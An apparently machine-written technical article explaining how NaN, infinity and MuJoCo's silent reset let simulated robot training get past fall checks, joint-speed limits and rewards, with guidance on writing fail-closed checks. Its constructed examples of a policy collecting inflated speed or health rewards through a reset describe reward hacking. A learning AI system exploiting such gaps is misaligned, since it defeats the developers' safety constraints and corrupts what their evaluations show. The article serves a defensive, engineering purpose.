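# NaN and infinity in simulated training: how they get past rewards, termination checks and safety constraints

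## Infinity, NaN and the checks a training simulation relies on

Engineers often train a robot's controller in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move under forces and contacts, before trying it on hardware. The training software runs the simulated robot through many short attempts, or episodes, and scores each one. It then adjusts the policy, the learned rule that chooses the robot's actions, to raise the scores. Everything in this loop is a number, including the height of the torso, the speed of a knee, the score, and the limit that a joint must not exceed.

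Computers store such quantities as floating-point numbers, a format that has a largest value. When a simulation goes wrong numerically, positions and velocities can grow past that value. The arithmetic then produces infinity, a special value for results too large to represent. Further arithmetic can turn infinity into NaN ("not a number"), the special value for an operation with no meaningful result. By default, neither value stops the program, and any test of whether NaN is above or below a limit comes out false. An ordinary fall test therefore doesn't register a fall when a robot's height is NaN, and a speed check doesn't register a violation when a joint's speed is NaN. Training uses an optimiser, a procedure that searches for high scores, and that search may reach states where these checks can't detect a failure.

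### Floating-point numbers and their special values

The rules come from IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all current processors follow. *The IEEE 754 Standard*, a set of training slides, lists editions from 1985, 2008 and 2019 and a further revision due to run until 2029. In the 2019 edition IEEE (2019), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines a finite binary number by a sign bit s, an exponent e and a significand m, the string of binary digits that carries the precision:

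(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ × m

The 32-bit format has 24 digits in m and exponents up to 127, so its largest finite value is 2¹²⁷ × (2 − 2⁻²³), just under 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The 64-bit format has 53 digits and exponents up to 1023, so its largest finite value is just under 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Both formats reserve the exponent pattern of all ones for special values. With this pattern, the value is infinity if the stored digits of m are all zero, and NaN otherwise. An array of joint angles can therefore contain infinity or NaN, and checking its data type won't reveal them.

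Squaring can push a 32-bit value past the maximum even when the value itself is far below it. Energy and penalty terms square speeds and forces, and any 32-bit value of 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) or more overflows to infinity when squared. Copying can also cause overflow. For example, 10³⁹ is well within the 64-bit range but becomes infinity when copied into a 32-bit array.

An overflow occurs when a result is too large for the format to hold. Under the default rounding rule, an overflow gives infinity with the appropriate sign, and so does dividing a nonzero number by zero. Goldberg (1991) explains why infinity is a safer answer than the largest finite number. Suppose a decimal format stops at 9.99 × 10⁹⁸, and a program computes √(x² + y²) for x = 3 × 10⁷⁰ and y = 4 × 10⁷⁰. The right answer is 5 × 10⁷⁰, but x² and y² both overflow. If overflow gives infinity, the program returns infinity. If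 overflow gave the largest finite number, the program would return 3.16 × 10⁴⁹, which is too small by a factor of more than 10²¹ but looks like an ordinary result.

Goldberg's rule for an operation on infinity is to replace infinity with a finite number and take the limit as that number grows. If no limit exists, the result is NaN.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| a result too large for the format | infinity, with the sign of the true result |
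| 1/0 and −1/0 | +infinity and −infinity |
| 3/infinity | 0 |
| 0/0, infinity/infinity | NaN |
| infinity − infinity | NaN |
| 0 × infinity | NaN |
| square root of a negative number | NaN |
| NaN + 1, NaN × 0 | NaN |

The last row shows propagation, the spread of a non-finite value (NaN or either infinity) into later results. Nearly all arithmetic on NaN gives NaN. The few exceptions are functions whose result does not depend on the NaN argument, such as raising it to the power zero. In a simulator, one NaN joint velocity enters the force calculation, and an update or two later the robot's whole state may be NaN.

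Infinity behaves less predictably because it can vanish during a calculation, so a finite result doesn't prove that nothing overflowed. For a very large x, the denominator of x/(x² + 1) overflows to infinity and the quotient comes out as 0 instead of roughly 1/x. In *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754*, William Kahan (1997), the standard's main designer, warned that an overflow "soon turns into NaN or, worse, misleading numbers".

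### How NaN and infinity compare with other numbers

A real number is either less than, equal to or greater than another. The standard adds a fourth relation, unordered, which holds whenever at least one side is NaN, even if NaN is compared with itself. Infinities, by contrast, are ordered. Plus infinity is greater than every finite number, minus infinity is less than every finite number, and two infinities of the same sign are equal.

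| Comparison | x = 0.5 | x = +infinity | x = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0.2 | false | false | false |
| x <= 0.2 | false | false | false |
| x > 0.2 | true | true | false |
| x >= 0.2 | true | true | false |
| x == 0.2 | false | false | false |
| x != 0.2 | true | true | true |
| x == x | true | true | false |

The bottom row gives programmers a way to detect NaN without a special function, since NaN is the only value that differs from itself. Goldberg described a consequence of the right-hand column in 1991. A loop of the form "do S until x >= 100" never ends once x becomes NaN, because its termination check is never satisfied. The functions min, max and clip have their own rules for NaN.

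People most often go wrong with NaN when they negate a comparison. For real numbers, "not less than" means the same as "greater than or equal". But if X or Y is NaN, NOT (X < Y) is true and X ≥ Y is false, according to a note in the standard.

### Why the arithmetic carries on

On older systems, a program that took the square root of −4 either halted or continued with an invented value. Goldberg reports that Fortran on IBM's System/370 printed an error message and returned 2.

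The case for a third way came from programs that search. A root-finder looks for a point where a function equals zero by making successive guesses. Kahan's example is the equation (tan x − arcsin x)/x⁴ = 0. Starting from a guess between 0.1 and 0.9, the method can jump to a point above 1, where arcsin has no real value. Halting there would end a search that might have succeeded, but if the function returns NaN, the root-finder can move back towards its previous guess and try again. Earlier machines, including the CDC 6600 of 1963, already had such values, but by Kahan's account nobody used them, because operating on one triggered a trap, which interrupts the program and hands control to an error handler.

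By default, IEEE 754 arithmetic handles an exception by returning a special value, raising a status flag and continuing. Each type of exception has its own flag, including overflow, division by zero and invalid operation, the type that produces a NaN. A flag stays raised until the program clears it, so the program can wait until a convenient point to check what happened. Kahan said of this design, "Deferred judgments are usually better judgments but not always, alas."

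Large-scale training adds a practical reason to keep a program running after a NaN appears. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a library that gives learning algorithms and simulated tasks a common interface, and describes running a batch of independent copies of a task side by side as crucial for modern research. If a NaN in one copy halted the program, it would halt all the other copies too.

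Deferring judgement on an invalid result works only if the program checks for it later. Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, the guidance that accompanies a popular set of learning algorithms, warns that these values spread through a training run without crashing it and eventually corrupt the model. Division by zero raises an error in plain Python, while NumPy, the usual array library, prints a warning and continues. Kahan complained that most programming languages had no name for the flags, which left programmers no direct way to read them. Code that never reads the flags relies on ordinary comparisons to catch these values, and those comparisons return false for NaN.

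### One training step

The example from here on is a four-legged walking robot, with numbers from the documentation for *Ant*, a standard benchmark task in Gymnasium. One training step runs as follows.

1. The simulator holds the state, the numbers that describe the system at one moment, chiefly positions and velocities. The robot starts with its torso at a height z of about 0.75 metres.
2. The policy receives an observation of the state and chooses an action, in this case eight joint torques between −1 and 1 newton-metre.
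3. The simulator updates the state. One update advances simulated time by one time step, here 0.01 seconds, and the robot gets five updates per action.
4. The reward function computes a score for the step. The robot earns 1 for being healthy and more for forward speed, and it loses a little for large torques and contact forces.
5. The termination check decides whether the episode ends, for example because the robot has fallen. The threshold for a fall is z = 0.2 metres.
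6. A constraint predicate, where the task has safety limits, tests whether the robot respects them. Here the limit is a joint speed of 10 radians per second, a figure chosen for illustration.

If the episode ends, a reset returns the robot to its starting position. Otherwise, the new state feeds into the next step. Towers and colleagues separate termination, which depends on the state, from truncation, which happens when time runs out. For the Ant, that is after 1,000 steps. The step counter is an integer independent of the physics, so it keeps working when every number in the state is NaN, and it may be the only thing that can still end the episode.

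### Fail-open and fail-closed checks

Suppose the simulation has failed and z is NaN. The obvious fall test then does this:

```
z = torso_height(state)               # z is NaN
if 0.2 > z: end_episode()             # 0.2 > NaN is false: no reset
state = simulate(state, next_action)  # the next step starts from NaN
```

This is a fail-open check: it lets NaN pass. A small change to the second line makes it a fail-closed check, one in which NaN counts as failure:

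```
if not (z >= 0.2): end_episode()      # NaN >= 0.2 is false, so "not" makes it true
```

The two tests differ only when z is NaN. Both are true when z is less than 0.2, but the second is also true when z is unordered with 0.2, as NaN always is. A reviewer who reads the code as school algebra will think the tests are equivalent and may well "simplify" the second into the first.

The fail-open form is common in working code. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*, part of a framework for training robots in simulation, ends an episode when the height of the robot's base is `< minimum_height`, and tests joint speeds with `abs(joint_vel) > max_velocity`. Both comparisons are false for NaN. The same file tests whether a robot has tipped over by comparing the arccosine of one component of the gravity direction with a limit. That test could create a NaN from a finite state,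 because arccosine has no real value outside the range −1 to 1. If rounding pushed the component slightly past −1 on a robot lying exactly upside down, the angle would be NaN and the check would not fire.

One function in the file does catch NaN. It ends the episode when the torque the controller computed is not close to the torque the simulator applied, using a negated closeness test. NaN is not close to anything, so the negation is true and the episode ends. The comments give torque clipping as the reason for the negated form, so the protection against NaN looks like a by-product.

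Turning the comparison round does not deal with infinity. A height of plus infinity satisfies z >= 0.2 and passes both versions of the fall test. An upper bound closes that gap, and the Ant has one at 1.0 metres:

| Height z | `0.2 > z` | `not (z >= 0.2)` | `not (0.2 <= z <= 1.0)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | continues | continues | continues |
| 0.1 | ends | ends | ends |
| −infinity | ends | ends | ends |
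| +infinity | continues | continues | ends |
| NaN | continues | ends | ends |

The joint-speed limit follows the same pattern. NaN passes a check written as "violated if |v| > 10" but fails one written as "respected only if |v| <= 10". Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the check is fail-closed only if the program treats false as a violation. It is therefore safer to write the condition that an acceptable value must meet and treat everything else as failure. With many joints, the same applies to how the program combines the results. If one joint's speed is NaN and the others are within the limit, `any(abs(v) > 10)` is false, while `not all(abs(v) <= 10)` is true.

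A separate test for non-finite values also distinguishes a numerical failure from a real fall. The Ant's documentation lists such a test beside the height range. MushroomRL, another library, has its own version of the robot, and its *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* treats the robot as healthy only if every state value is finite and `min_z <= z_pos <= max_z`. Either condition alone would catch a NaN height, but the finiteness test also covers the velocities and joint angles, which the height test doesn't check. In mjlab, another robot-training framework, the test is optional. Its documentation page *Terminations* lists a function named `nan_detection` and the usual height test, but the developer has to register each check by name, and the sample configuration registers only a time limit and an orientation test.

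Both defences depend on the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Kahan found compilers that treated `!(x < y)` and `x >= y` as interchangeable, and others that replaced `x == x` with a constant "true". The first substitution can turn a fail-closed check back into a fail-open one, and the second removes the simplest test for NaN. The source code looks correct in both cases, so the way to detect these substitutions is to test the compiled program with a NaN.

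## How a simulation reaches infinity, and how to keep it stable

Overflow in a physics simulator usually begins with a time step that is too long for the forces in the model. A real robot moves continuously, but a simulator computes its motion only at separate instants. At each update the simulator works out the forces from the current state, divides them by mass to get the accelerations a, and treats those accelerations as constant for the whole time step h. The usual method, semi-implicit Euler, updates the velocity v first and then uses the new velocity to update the position x:

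v_new = v + h × a

x_new = x + h × v_new

The older explicit Euler method moves the mass with the old velocity instead. Morgan and Qiao (2009), in *Analysis of Damped Mass-Spring Systems for Sound Synthesis*, ran both methods on a spring with no damping. With explicit Euler, the spring gained energy until the result was meaningless, while the semi-implicit method kept the size of the vibration constant. The *Computation* section of the documentation for MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the Ant task, calls the semi-implicit method "strictly better", and MuJoCo doesn't offer the explicit one.

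### Why stiff springs need short steps

A spring pulls a displaced mass back towards its rest position, and the pull weakens as the mass returns. The simulator, however, holds the force constant until the next update. If the time step is too long, the mass overshoots the rest position and lands further out on the other side, where the pull is stronger, so the next overshoot is larger. This unbounded growth caused by numerical error is called a blow-up. Stiff contacts can fail in the same way, because many engines model a contact as a very stiff spring that pushes overlapping bodies apart.

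The limit depends on the spring's natural frequency, ω = √(k/m) radians per second for stiffness k and mass m. Eliminating the velocity from the two update rules leaves a rule for the position alone:

xₙ₊₁ = (2 − ω²h²) xₙ − xₙ₋₁

A solution of the form xₙ = zⁿ must satisfy z² − (2 − ω²h²)z + 1 = 0. The two roots multiply to 1, so either both have size 1 and the mass oscillates steadily, or one is larger than 1 and the motion grows. Both have size 1 only if their sum, 2 − ω²h², lies between −2 and 2, so the simulation is stable when ωh is below 2. *Variable Step Size Destabilizes the Störmer/Leapfrog/Verlet Method* (Skeel, 1993) gives the same argument for a close relative of semi-implicit Euler.

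A robot has many natural frequencies, and the highest one limits how large the time step can be. A single stiff joint or light toe can therefore make the whole simulation unstable.

### A spring that overflows

A 1 kg mass on a spring of 62,500 newtons per metre has a natural frequency of 250 radians per second, so the step must be shorter than 0.008 seconds to stay stable. At the Ant's step of 0.01 seconds, ωh is 2.5 and the equation becomes z² + 4.25z + 1 = 0. Its roots are −0.25 and −4, so one part of the motion dies away while the other is multiplied by −4 at every update.

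A start at x = 1 metre and v = 125 metres per second contains only the growing part, so the position runs 1, −4, 16, −64 and so on. Almost any other start also contains some of the growing part. A disturbance of one nanometre instead of one metre would delay the overflow by only about 15 updates.

By this growth alone, the position would pass the 32-bit limit of about 2¹²⁸ at step 64 and the 64-bit limit of about 2¹⁰²⁴ at step 512. It never gets that far as a finite number, because the spring force is 62,500 times larger and overflows first. In 32-bit arithmetic, the force overflows when the simulator computes it from the position at step 57. The next two updates, in an engine with no checks of its own, go as follows:

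```
update 58
  force = -62500 * (-2.1e34)           = +infinity   # true value 1.3e39
  v     = -2.6e36 + 0.01 * infinity    = +infinity
  x     = -2.1e34 + 0.01 * infinity    = +infinity

update 59
  force = -62500 * infinity            = -infinity
  v     = infinity + 0.01 * (-infinity)
        = infinity - infinity          = NaN
  x     = infinity + 0.01 * NaN        = NaN
```

The spring force reverses direction at each update, as it should when the mass changes sides, and this reversal leads to the subtraction of infinity from infinity. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same sequence starts from the position at step 505 and produces NaN at step 507.

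### Finite but impossible values

The mass is moving faster than light by step 11, after 0.11 seconds of simulated time. The first NaN appears at 0.59 seconds in 32-bit arithmetic and at 5.07 seconds in 64-bit arithmetic. With five updates per action, as in the Ant task, the 64-bit version sends the training software 101 finite states in a row. Nearly all of them are physically impossible, but they all pass checks for NaN and infinity.

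Some simulations fail without any value reaching infinity. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded every physics step while robot policies performed simulated manipulation tasks. In one episode, a robot put a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark counted the episode as a policy failure. Every number in the episode was finite, and 22 metres per second is not an unusual speed for a thrown object.

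Energy gives an earlier warning than the size of any one value. A real undamped spring keeps its total energy constant, while the energy in the example grows sixteenfold at every update. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed energy reaches infinity at step 29, thirty updates before the first NaN. The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation associates instability with increasing energy, and the engine reports kinetic and potential energy if the user enables this option.

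A fixed energy limit is a crude test for a robot, because its motors legitimately add energy. A better test compares the rise in energy with the most work the motors could have done. A motor limited to 1 newton-metre, on a joint turning at 10 radians per second, can add at most 0.1 joules in 0.01 seconds. The can had no motor, so its gain of 2.4 joules would fail this test.

### What an agent can influence

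The developer chooses the time step, but the agent's actions decide which forces and frequencies the simulator has to handle.

| What the agent does | Why it causes trouble | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands very large torques | velocities jump within one update | bound the actions | less strength available |
| Reverses its torques at every action | feeds energy into the fastest vibrations | filter the actions or limit their rate of change | slower reactions |
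| Raises controller gains | the controller acts as a stiff spring | cap the gains; add damping or armature | looser or slower tracking |
| Drives bodies deep into each other | the engine pushes them apart violently | softer contacts; a limit on separation speed | bodies sink into each other |
| Presses heavy bodies against light ones | approximate contact solvers leave large errors | closer masses, or an exact solver | less realism, or slower updates |
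| Commands an orientation of zero length | normalising it computes 0/0 | reject or replace it | one extra test |
| Chooses its own body, where the search covers design | light, stiff parts raise the highest frequency | limits on mass, size and stiffness | fewer designs |

**Gains.** A typical position controller applies a spring-like torque proportional to the joint's position error, minus a damping torque proportional to its speed. *Control Gain Tuning (Discrete-Time)*, in the documentation for the robotics simulator DART, recommends keeping ωh comfortably below 1, and often near 0.1 for stiff, accurate tracking. *Ostrich* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) reports that when the simulator computes the torque from the old state, the controller becomes unstable once h² times the position gain exceeds the joint's inertia. The limit for an undamped spring is four times higher.

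**Damping.** DART's *Simulation Stability Checklist* lists the first remedies for a blow-up in order: shorten the step, reduce stiffness, add damping and clamp the commands. Damping can make matters worse, though, if the simulator computes the damping force from the old velocity. With γ as the damping coefficient divided by the mass, Morgan and Qiao's stability condition becomes

(ωh)² ≤ 4 − 2γh

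With critical damping, just enough to stop the example spring oscillating, the longest stable step falls from 8 to 3.3 milliseconds. If the simulator instead computes damping from the velocity at the end of the step, the minus sign becomes a plus and damping allows a longer step. MuJoCo does this by default for damping set in the joint definition. Damping is therefore safer there than in controller code that computes a torque from the last observed velocity.

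**Armature** is extra inertia at a joint that represents the spinning rotor of its motor. It lowers the natural frequency. Raising the example's mass from 1 to 1.6 kg would bring ωh down to 1.98, just inside the limit. The extra inertia is realistic up to the amount the real motor and gearbox have. Any more makes the simulated joint more sluggish than the real one.

A clamp has to limit the force that is growing. Bounding the policy's actions does not help the example spring, because it blows up with no action at all. If the spring were a controller with its output limited to 1,000 newtons, the velocity could change by at most 10 metres per second per update. The controller would still shake the mass back and forth, but the speed could no longer grow geometrically.

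**Mass ratios.** A light body on a stiff spring has a high natural frequency. With a mass of 0.1 kg instead of 1 kg, the example needs a time step below 2.5 milliseconds. Large mass ratios can also destabilize iterative solvers, which find contact and joint forces by repeated approximation. *Stable Simulations*, guidance from AGX engine maker Algoryx, warns that a body of mass 0.1 interacting with one of mass 100 can be unstable under an iterative solver. Algoryx's default solver solves joints and the main contact forces exactly and can handle ratios of up to 1 to 100,000 with some settings, but it slows down badly when many objects pile up.

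Most engines store a body's orientation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. Rounding and integration errors change that sum, so engines restore it by dividing each number by the quaternion's length. A policy that outputs a target orientation as four raw numbers can output four zeros, and dividing by their length immediately gives NaN, with no earlier growth in the values to detect. The environment should check the length before dividing.

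**Body design.** Halving every length of a body at the same density divides its masses by 8 and its rotational inertias by 32. If the joint springs stay the same, their natural frequencies rise by a factor of about 5.7, so a time step that suited the original body may be too long for the smaller one. Evolved virtual creatures have gained energy from similar integration errors. Computing each candidate body's highest natural frequency before simulating it would catch many bodies that need a shorter step.

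### Contacts that throw objects

The can in Zhou and colleagues' episode flew out because PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine, wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket wall. The median detected overlap across 99 such events in that task was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second for an overlap of that size.

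To compare remedies, the researchers placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, without a robot, and counted how often the engine threw it.

| Engine and setting | Positions in which the can was thrown | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, the benchmark's settings | 91% | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 10 cm |
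| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, contact time constant 20 ms | 5% | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, contact time constant 8 ms | 42% | 3.8 cm |

Adding solver iterations, which an engineer might well try first, sent the can further. Lowering the maximum separation speed helped, and so did softer contacts, which remove an overlap over several steps. In MuJoCo the time constant sets that softness, and making contacts harder by shortening it from 20 to 8 milliseconds made throws about eight times as common. However, *Integration parameters*, in the documentation for another engine, Rapier, notes that softer contacts let bodies sink further into each other, while very hard ones may jitter.

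The limit on separation speed also changed the tasks. When it was on for whole episodes, one policy's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. Correcting the faulty overlap test in PhysX worked better. The same policy then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes across five container tasks, compared with 89 before the correction, and the engine threw no objects.

Real overlaps have the same effect, and they can be present before the agent acts. Algoryx warns that bodies that start in contact can make a simulation "explode". Zhou and colleagues found objects inside the floor or table in 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states of LIBERO, a popular manipulation benchmark. MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 metres per second. The objects came to rest before the policy acted, and the overlaps barely changed the scores, but randomly generated starting positions could produce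 deeper overlaps.

### Shorter steps

Shortening the step is the most general remedy, but it requires more updates. Bringing the example spring to ωh = 0.1 takes a step of 0.4 milliseconds, which means 25 times as many updates. A step just below the stability limit needs fewer updates but is inaccurate. Morgan and Qiao show that the simulated vibration runs increasingly fast as ωh rises, and at the limit its frequency is 57% too high.

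The right step size also changes during an episode. *CENIC* (2025) points out that a dropped object or a failed grasp can introduce much faster motion than the developer planned for. Exploring policies drop things often. *CENIC* presents an integrator that estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error is too large. Adaptive steps don't have to slow every copy of a task. In a test from *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), 20 copies of a simulated ball hit the ground at different times, and each copy shortened its step only around its own impact.

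Varying the step without an error estimate is risky because, as Skeel proved, the ωh < 2 stability guarantee holds only for a fixed step. If the example spring alternates between steps of 4.8 and 7.2 milliseconds, each stable on its own, its motion grows by a factor of about 1.8 with every pair of updates.

### Implicit integration

An implicit method computes the force from the state at the end of the step instead of the start. This requires solving an equation at every update, but the force then accounts for where the mass will be, so it can't cause a growing overshoot. For the example spring, the fully implicit method (backward Euler) multiplies the size of the motion by 1/√(1 + ω²h²), or 0.37, at each update. The simulation is stable at any step length, but a spring that should vibrate forever has almost stopped after five updates.

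Despite their names, MuJoCo's `implicit` and `implicitfast` integrators don't stabilise a stiff, undamped spring, because they use end-of-step values only for forces that depend on velocity. `implicitfast` is nonetheless the recommended choice for most models. A newer option, `discrete`, dates from September 2026 and also covers forces that depend on position. It replaces the inertia M with M + hD + h²K, where h is the step length, D the damping and K the stiffness. The example's 1 kg mass then responds as if it were 1 + 0.01² × 62,500 = 7.25 kg. The option is still under development, and it adds contact damping that increases with the step length.

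No integrator suits every model. MuJoCo's documentation describes a complicated pendulum that diverges under `implicitfast`, loses energy under `implicit` and conserves it well under a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times per step.

Where contacts are stiff, the gain in step length can be large. Kučera and Zimmermann compared three engines against recordings of a three-wheeled robot driving over a pallet to find the longest step at which each stayed accurate. The limit was 0.1 seconds for their own implicit engine, Ostrich, 2 milliseconds for MuJoCo, and 0.5 milliseconds for an engine that models contacts as explicit springs, which diverged at longer steps. A 6-second run therefore took 60, 3,000 and 12,000 updates respectively. In the explicit-spring engine, the gradients that the optimiser used to adjust the wheel commands were also non-finite beyond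 about 2 seconds, even at a step short enough for stable motion.

Each implicit update takes more computation, so the advantage shrinks where short steps are not the main limit on speed. Ostrich also models every impact without bounce, and the comparison covers only one robot. *Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (2025) nevertheless reports a similar advantage for soft robots. Policies needed almost the same number of environment steps in either simulator, but training finished much sooner in the implicit one, especially on tasks with contact.

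### Learned world models

Some agents train inside a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The training software feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so errors can compound as they do in the spring. An error of size 1 that grows by 10% at each step passes the 32-bit limit after 931 steps, within one 1,000-step Ant episode. This can happen even when one-step predictions are accurate, because the network soon receives inputs unlike any in its training data.

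Developers can keep a learned simulator stable by training the network on its own multi-step predictions, keeping the simulated episodes short, or bounding the outputs. The network has no stiffness or time step to adjust. A bound prevents overflow, but a prediction held at the bound is still wrong, and a check for non-finite values will not detect it.

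## What physics engines do when the state is no longer finite

If a simulation blows up despite these precautions, the engine determines what the training software receives next. MuJoCo normally resets the whole model to a reference pose and continues. Other engines continue with NaN, stop with an error, or remove the affected body from the simulation. The table shows how each response affects the Ant task if the task's own code doesn't check for non-finite values.

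| Engine's response | Reward for forward motion | Fall test `0.2 > z` |
|---|---|---|
| Resets the model silently | finite, but includes the jump back to the start | finds a standing robot |
| Carries on with NaN | NaN | false, so the episode continues |
| Stops with an error | none | does not run |
| Drops the affected body | zero or NaN, depending on the last stored position | gives the same answer at every step |

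The first response, a silent reset, is the hardest to notice. The simulator returns to its starting state after a numerical failure but doesn't end the episode. Every number it then outputs is finite and plausible, so even a fail-closed check passes.

### MuJoCo's three checks

The function `mj_step` advances a MuJoCo simulation by one time step. In version 3.11.0, which MuJoCo's *Changelog* dates to 27 July 2026, it works in this order:

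```
check positions        # the state left by the previous update
check velocities
compute accelerations
check accelerations
integrate              # new velocities and positions; clock + one time step
```

According to MuJoCo's documentation, the checks reset the simulation automatically if any value has become invalid or too large. MuJoCo's *Globals*, the list of the engine's constants, gives the limit as an absolute value of 10¹⁰ for each position, velocity and acceleration. This limit catches numerical failure but not implausible physics. A robot nine million kilometres from its starting point would not trigger a reset, nor would the can that PhysX threw out of the basket at 22 metres per second.

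`mj_step` integrates last, so the state it returns isn't checked until the next call. With the semi-implicit Euler method, a velocity and an acceleration that have just passed the checks can't produce an infinite velocity in one update. At a step of 0.01 seconds, the new speed is at most 1.01 × 10¹⁰. The reward code is therefore unlikely to receive NaN from MuJoCo's default configuration, but it can receive a speed of billions of metres per second.

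The checks act early on the unstable spring from the previous section. After nine updates, its position is −262,144 metres and its acceleration is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ metres per second squared, so the tenth update triggers a reset. With five updates per action, the training software receives a position of −1,024 metres after the first action and a mass at rest at position zero after the second.

MuJoCo also prevents some non-finite values from arising. In almost all cases it replaces a denominator smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ with 10⁻¹⁵, silently, according to its documentation. A ratio of 0/0 then comes out as 0, which no check for NaN or infinity will catch.

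### What the reset changes

The reset returns every position to the model's reference configuration, including the positions of objects the robot has pushed, and sets velocities, controls and the clock to zero. The reference configuration is stored in the model file. It may differ from the poses in which the task starts its episodes, because many tasks use another stored pose or add random variation.

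Zeroing the controls removes the policy's torques for the rest of the action. Suppose the environment sets the eight joint torques once and then runs five updates. If the third update fails, MuJoCo resets the robot and completes that update and the remaining two with no torque. The environment then computes the reward as if the policy's action had produced the result.

The following two examples are constructed and do not describe a trained agent.

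**A jump that counts as speed.** The Ant has drifted backwards to x = −3 metres when one of its accelerations passes the limit. MuJoCo returns it to x = 0. The task computes forward speed as the change in x divided by the 0.05 seconds that an action lasts:

(0 − (−3)) / 0.05 = +60 metres per second

A robot walking at 1 metre per second would need 60 actions to earn as much.

Whether an agent gains from this reset depends on the rest of the reward. Rewards for displacement add up along the path, so a robot that walked from 0 to −3 metres has already lost 60 points, and the jump back to 0 only restores them. The agent gains if it never lost those points, for example because the reward clips negative speeds to zero or because episodes start at −3 metres. A robot that has reached x = +3 metres loses 60 points when MuJoCo resets it. The jump from −3 metres would mislead anyone who ranks policies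 by their highest speed in a single step, whatever the total reward.

A MuJoCo reset can hide a fall from the termination check. For example, an Ant may be tipping over, with its torso at 0.3 metres when an action begins. Without a reset, the torso would drop to 0.15 metres by the end of the action, below the 0.2-metre threshold, and the episode would end. But in the third update, a leg hits the floor hard enough to push an acceleration past the limit. MuJoCo puts the robot back at its standing height of 0.75 metres, and it sinks by only a few millimetres in the rest of the action. The termination check runs after the fifth update, and the robot passes as healthy. If this happens at step 400 of 1,000, the agent can collect up to 600 more points for staying healthy.

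The same reset can hide a safety violation. A joint that exceeded its limit of 10 radians per second early in the action is almost at rest by the time the constraint check runs.

### The clock and the warning counter

The clock gives the reset away because MuJoCo sets it to zero along with the velocities. Integration still follows, so after the failed update the clock reads one time step. If the third of five updates fails at a step of 0.01 seconds, an action that began at 12.50 seconds ends at 0.03 seconds instead of 12.55. Code can test for this after every action:

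```
before = data.time
mj_step(model, data, nstep=5)
silent_reset = not (abs(data.time - before - 0.05) < 1e-6)
```

Comparing the clock with its expected value catches resets that checking whether it went backwards would miss. During the first action of an episode, a reset at the third update leaves the clock at 0.03 seconds, which is later than the starting time of zero but earlier than the expected 0.05. The comparison still misses a failure in the first update of an episode that starts at time zero, because the clock then shows the expected value. An invalid starting state could cause such a failure, so the starting state is worth checking separately.

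To support this use of the clock, MuJoCo's developers changed the Python module that runs batches of simulated trajectories so that its recorded states include time. The change came in version 3.1.2, which the release notes date to February 2024. Safety, a software-security company that republishes the notes, reproduces the stated reason as "enabling divergence detection by inspecting time".

The warning counter is a less reliable record. MuJoCo counts warnings of each type and stores the index of the joint or other element involved. Its documentation says that a reset clears these counts. In the C source of releases up to 2025, each check adds its own warning back after the automatic reset, so the counter is 1 even after repeated failures of the same type, and the next ordinary episode reset clears it. Training code therefore has to read the counter after every action and keep its own total.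 By default, MuJoCo also prints the text of a warning when that type first occurs and writes it to `MUJOCO_LOG.TXT`, but the reward and termination code doesn't read that file.

dm_control, DeepMind's library of control tasks built on MuJoCo, uses the counters to turn a silent reset into an error. Its releases up to 2025 compare the counts before and after each step and raise an exception if one has risen. Environments built with its Composer module can instead end the episode with a reward of zero.

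A developer can also switch the reset off. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists a flag named `autoreset`, which is on by default:

```
<option>
  <flag autoreset="disable"/>
</option>
```

Without the automatic reset, an invalid value stays in the state and MuJoCo behaves like the engines that carry on with NaN. The environment can then detect the failure, but only if it tests for non-finite values. mjlab has a similarly named setting, `auto_reset`, which controls whether the environment restarts copies whose episodes have ended. mjlab introduced it in version 1.3.0, in April 2026. Turning it off does not change how MuJoCo responds to a numerical failure.

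### Engines that carry on with NaN

The same robot model can behave differently on a GPU. MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version that MuJoCo officially released with version 3.5.0 in February 2026, steps many copies of a simulation at once. In mjlab, which runs on it, NaN and infinity can get from the physics state into the policy network. mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* gives the error message that users typically see:

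`normal expects all elements of std >= 0.0`

The policy samples its actions from a normal distribution, and std is the standard deviation the network computed for it. The test behind the message is fail-closed, but it runs in the learning software, after the reward and termination code has processed the invalid state. The message also doesn't mention physics, so a developer may start by looking for a fault in the network. Besides its optional termination check, mjlab has a recorder that looks for non-finite values after each step, as mjlab's *NaN Guard* explains.

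MJX, a version of MuJoCo for GPUs and similar hardware, and the physics engine Brax both use the numerical library JAX. JAX raises no error for NaN unless the user turns on a debugging option, so the environment has to test for NaN itself.

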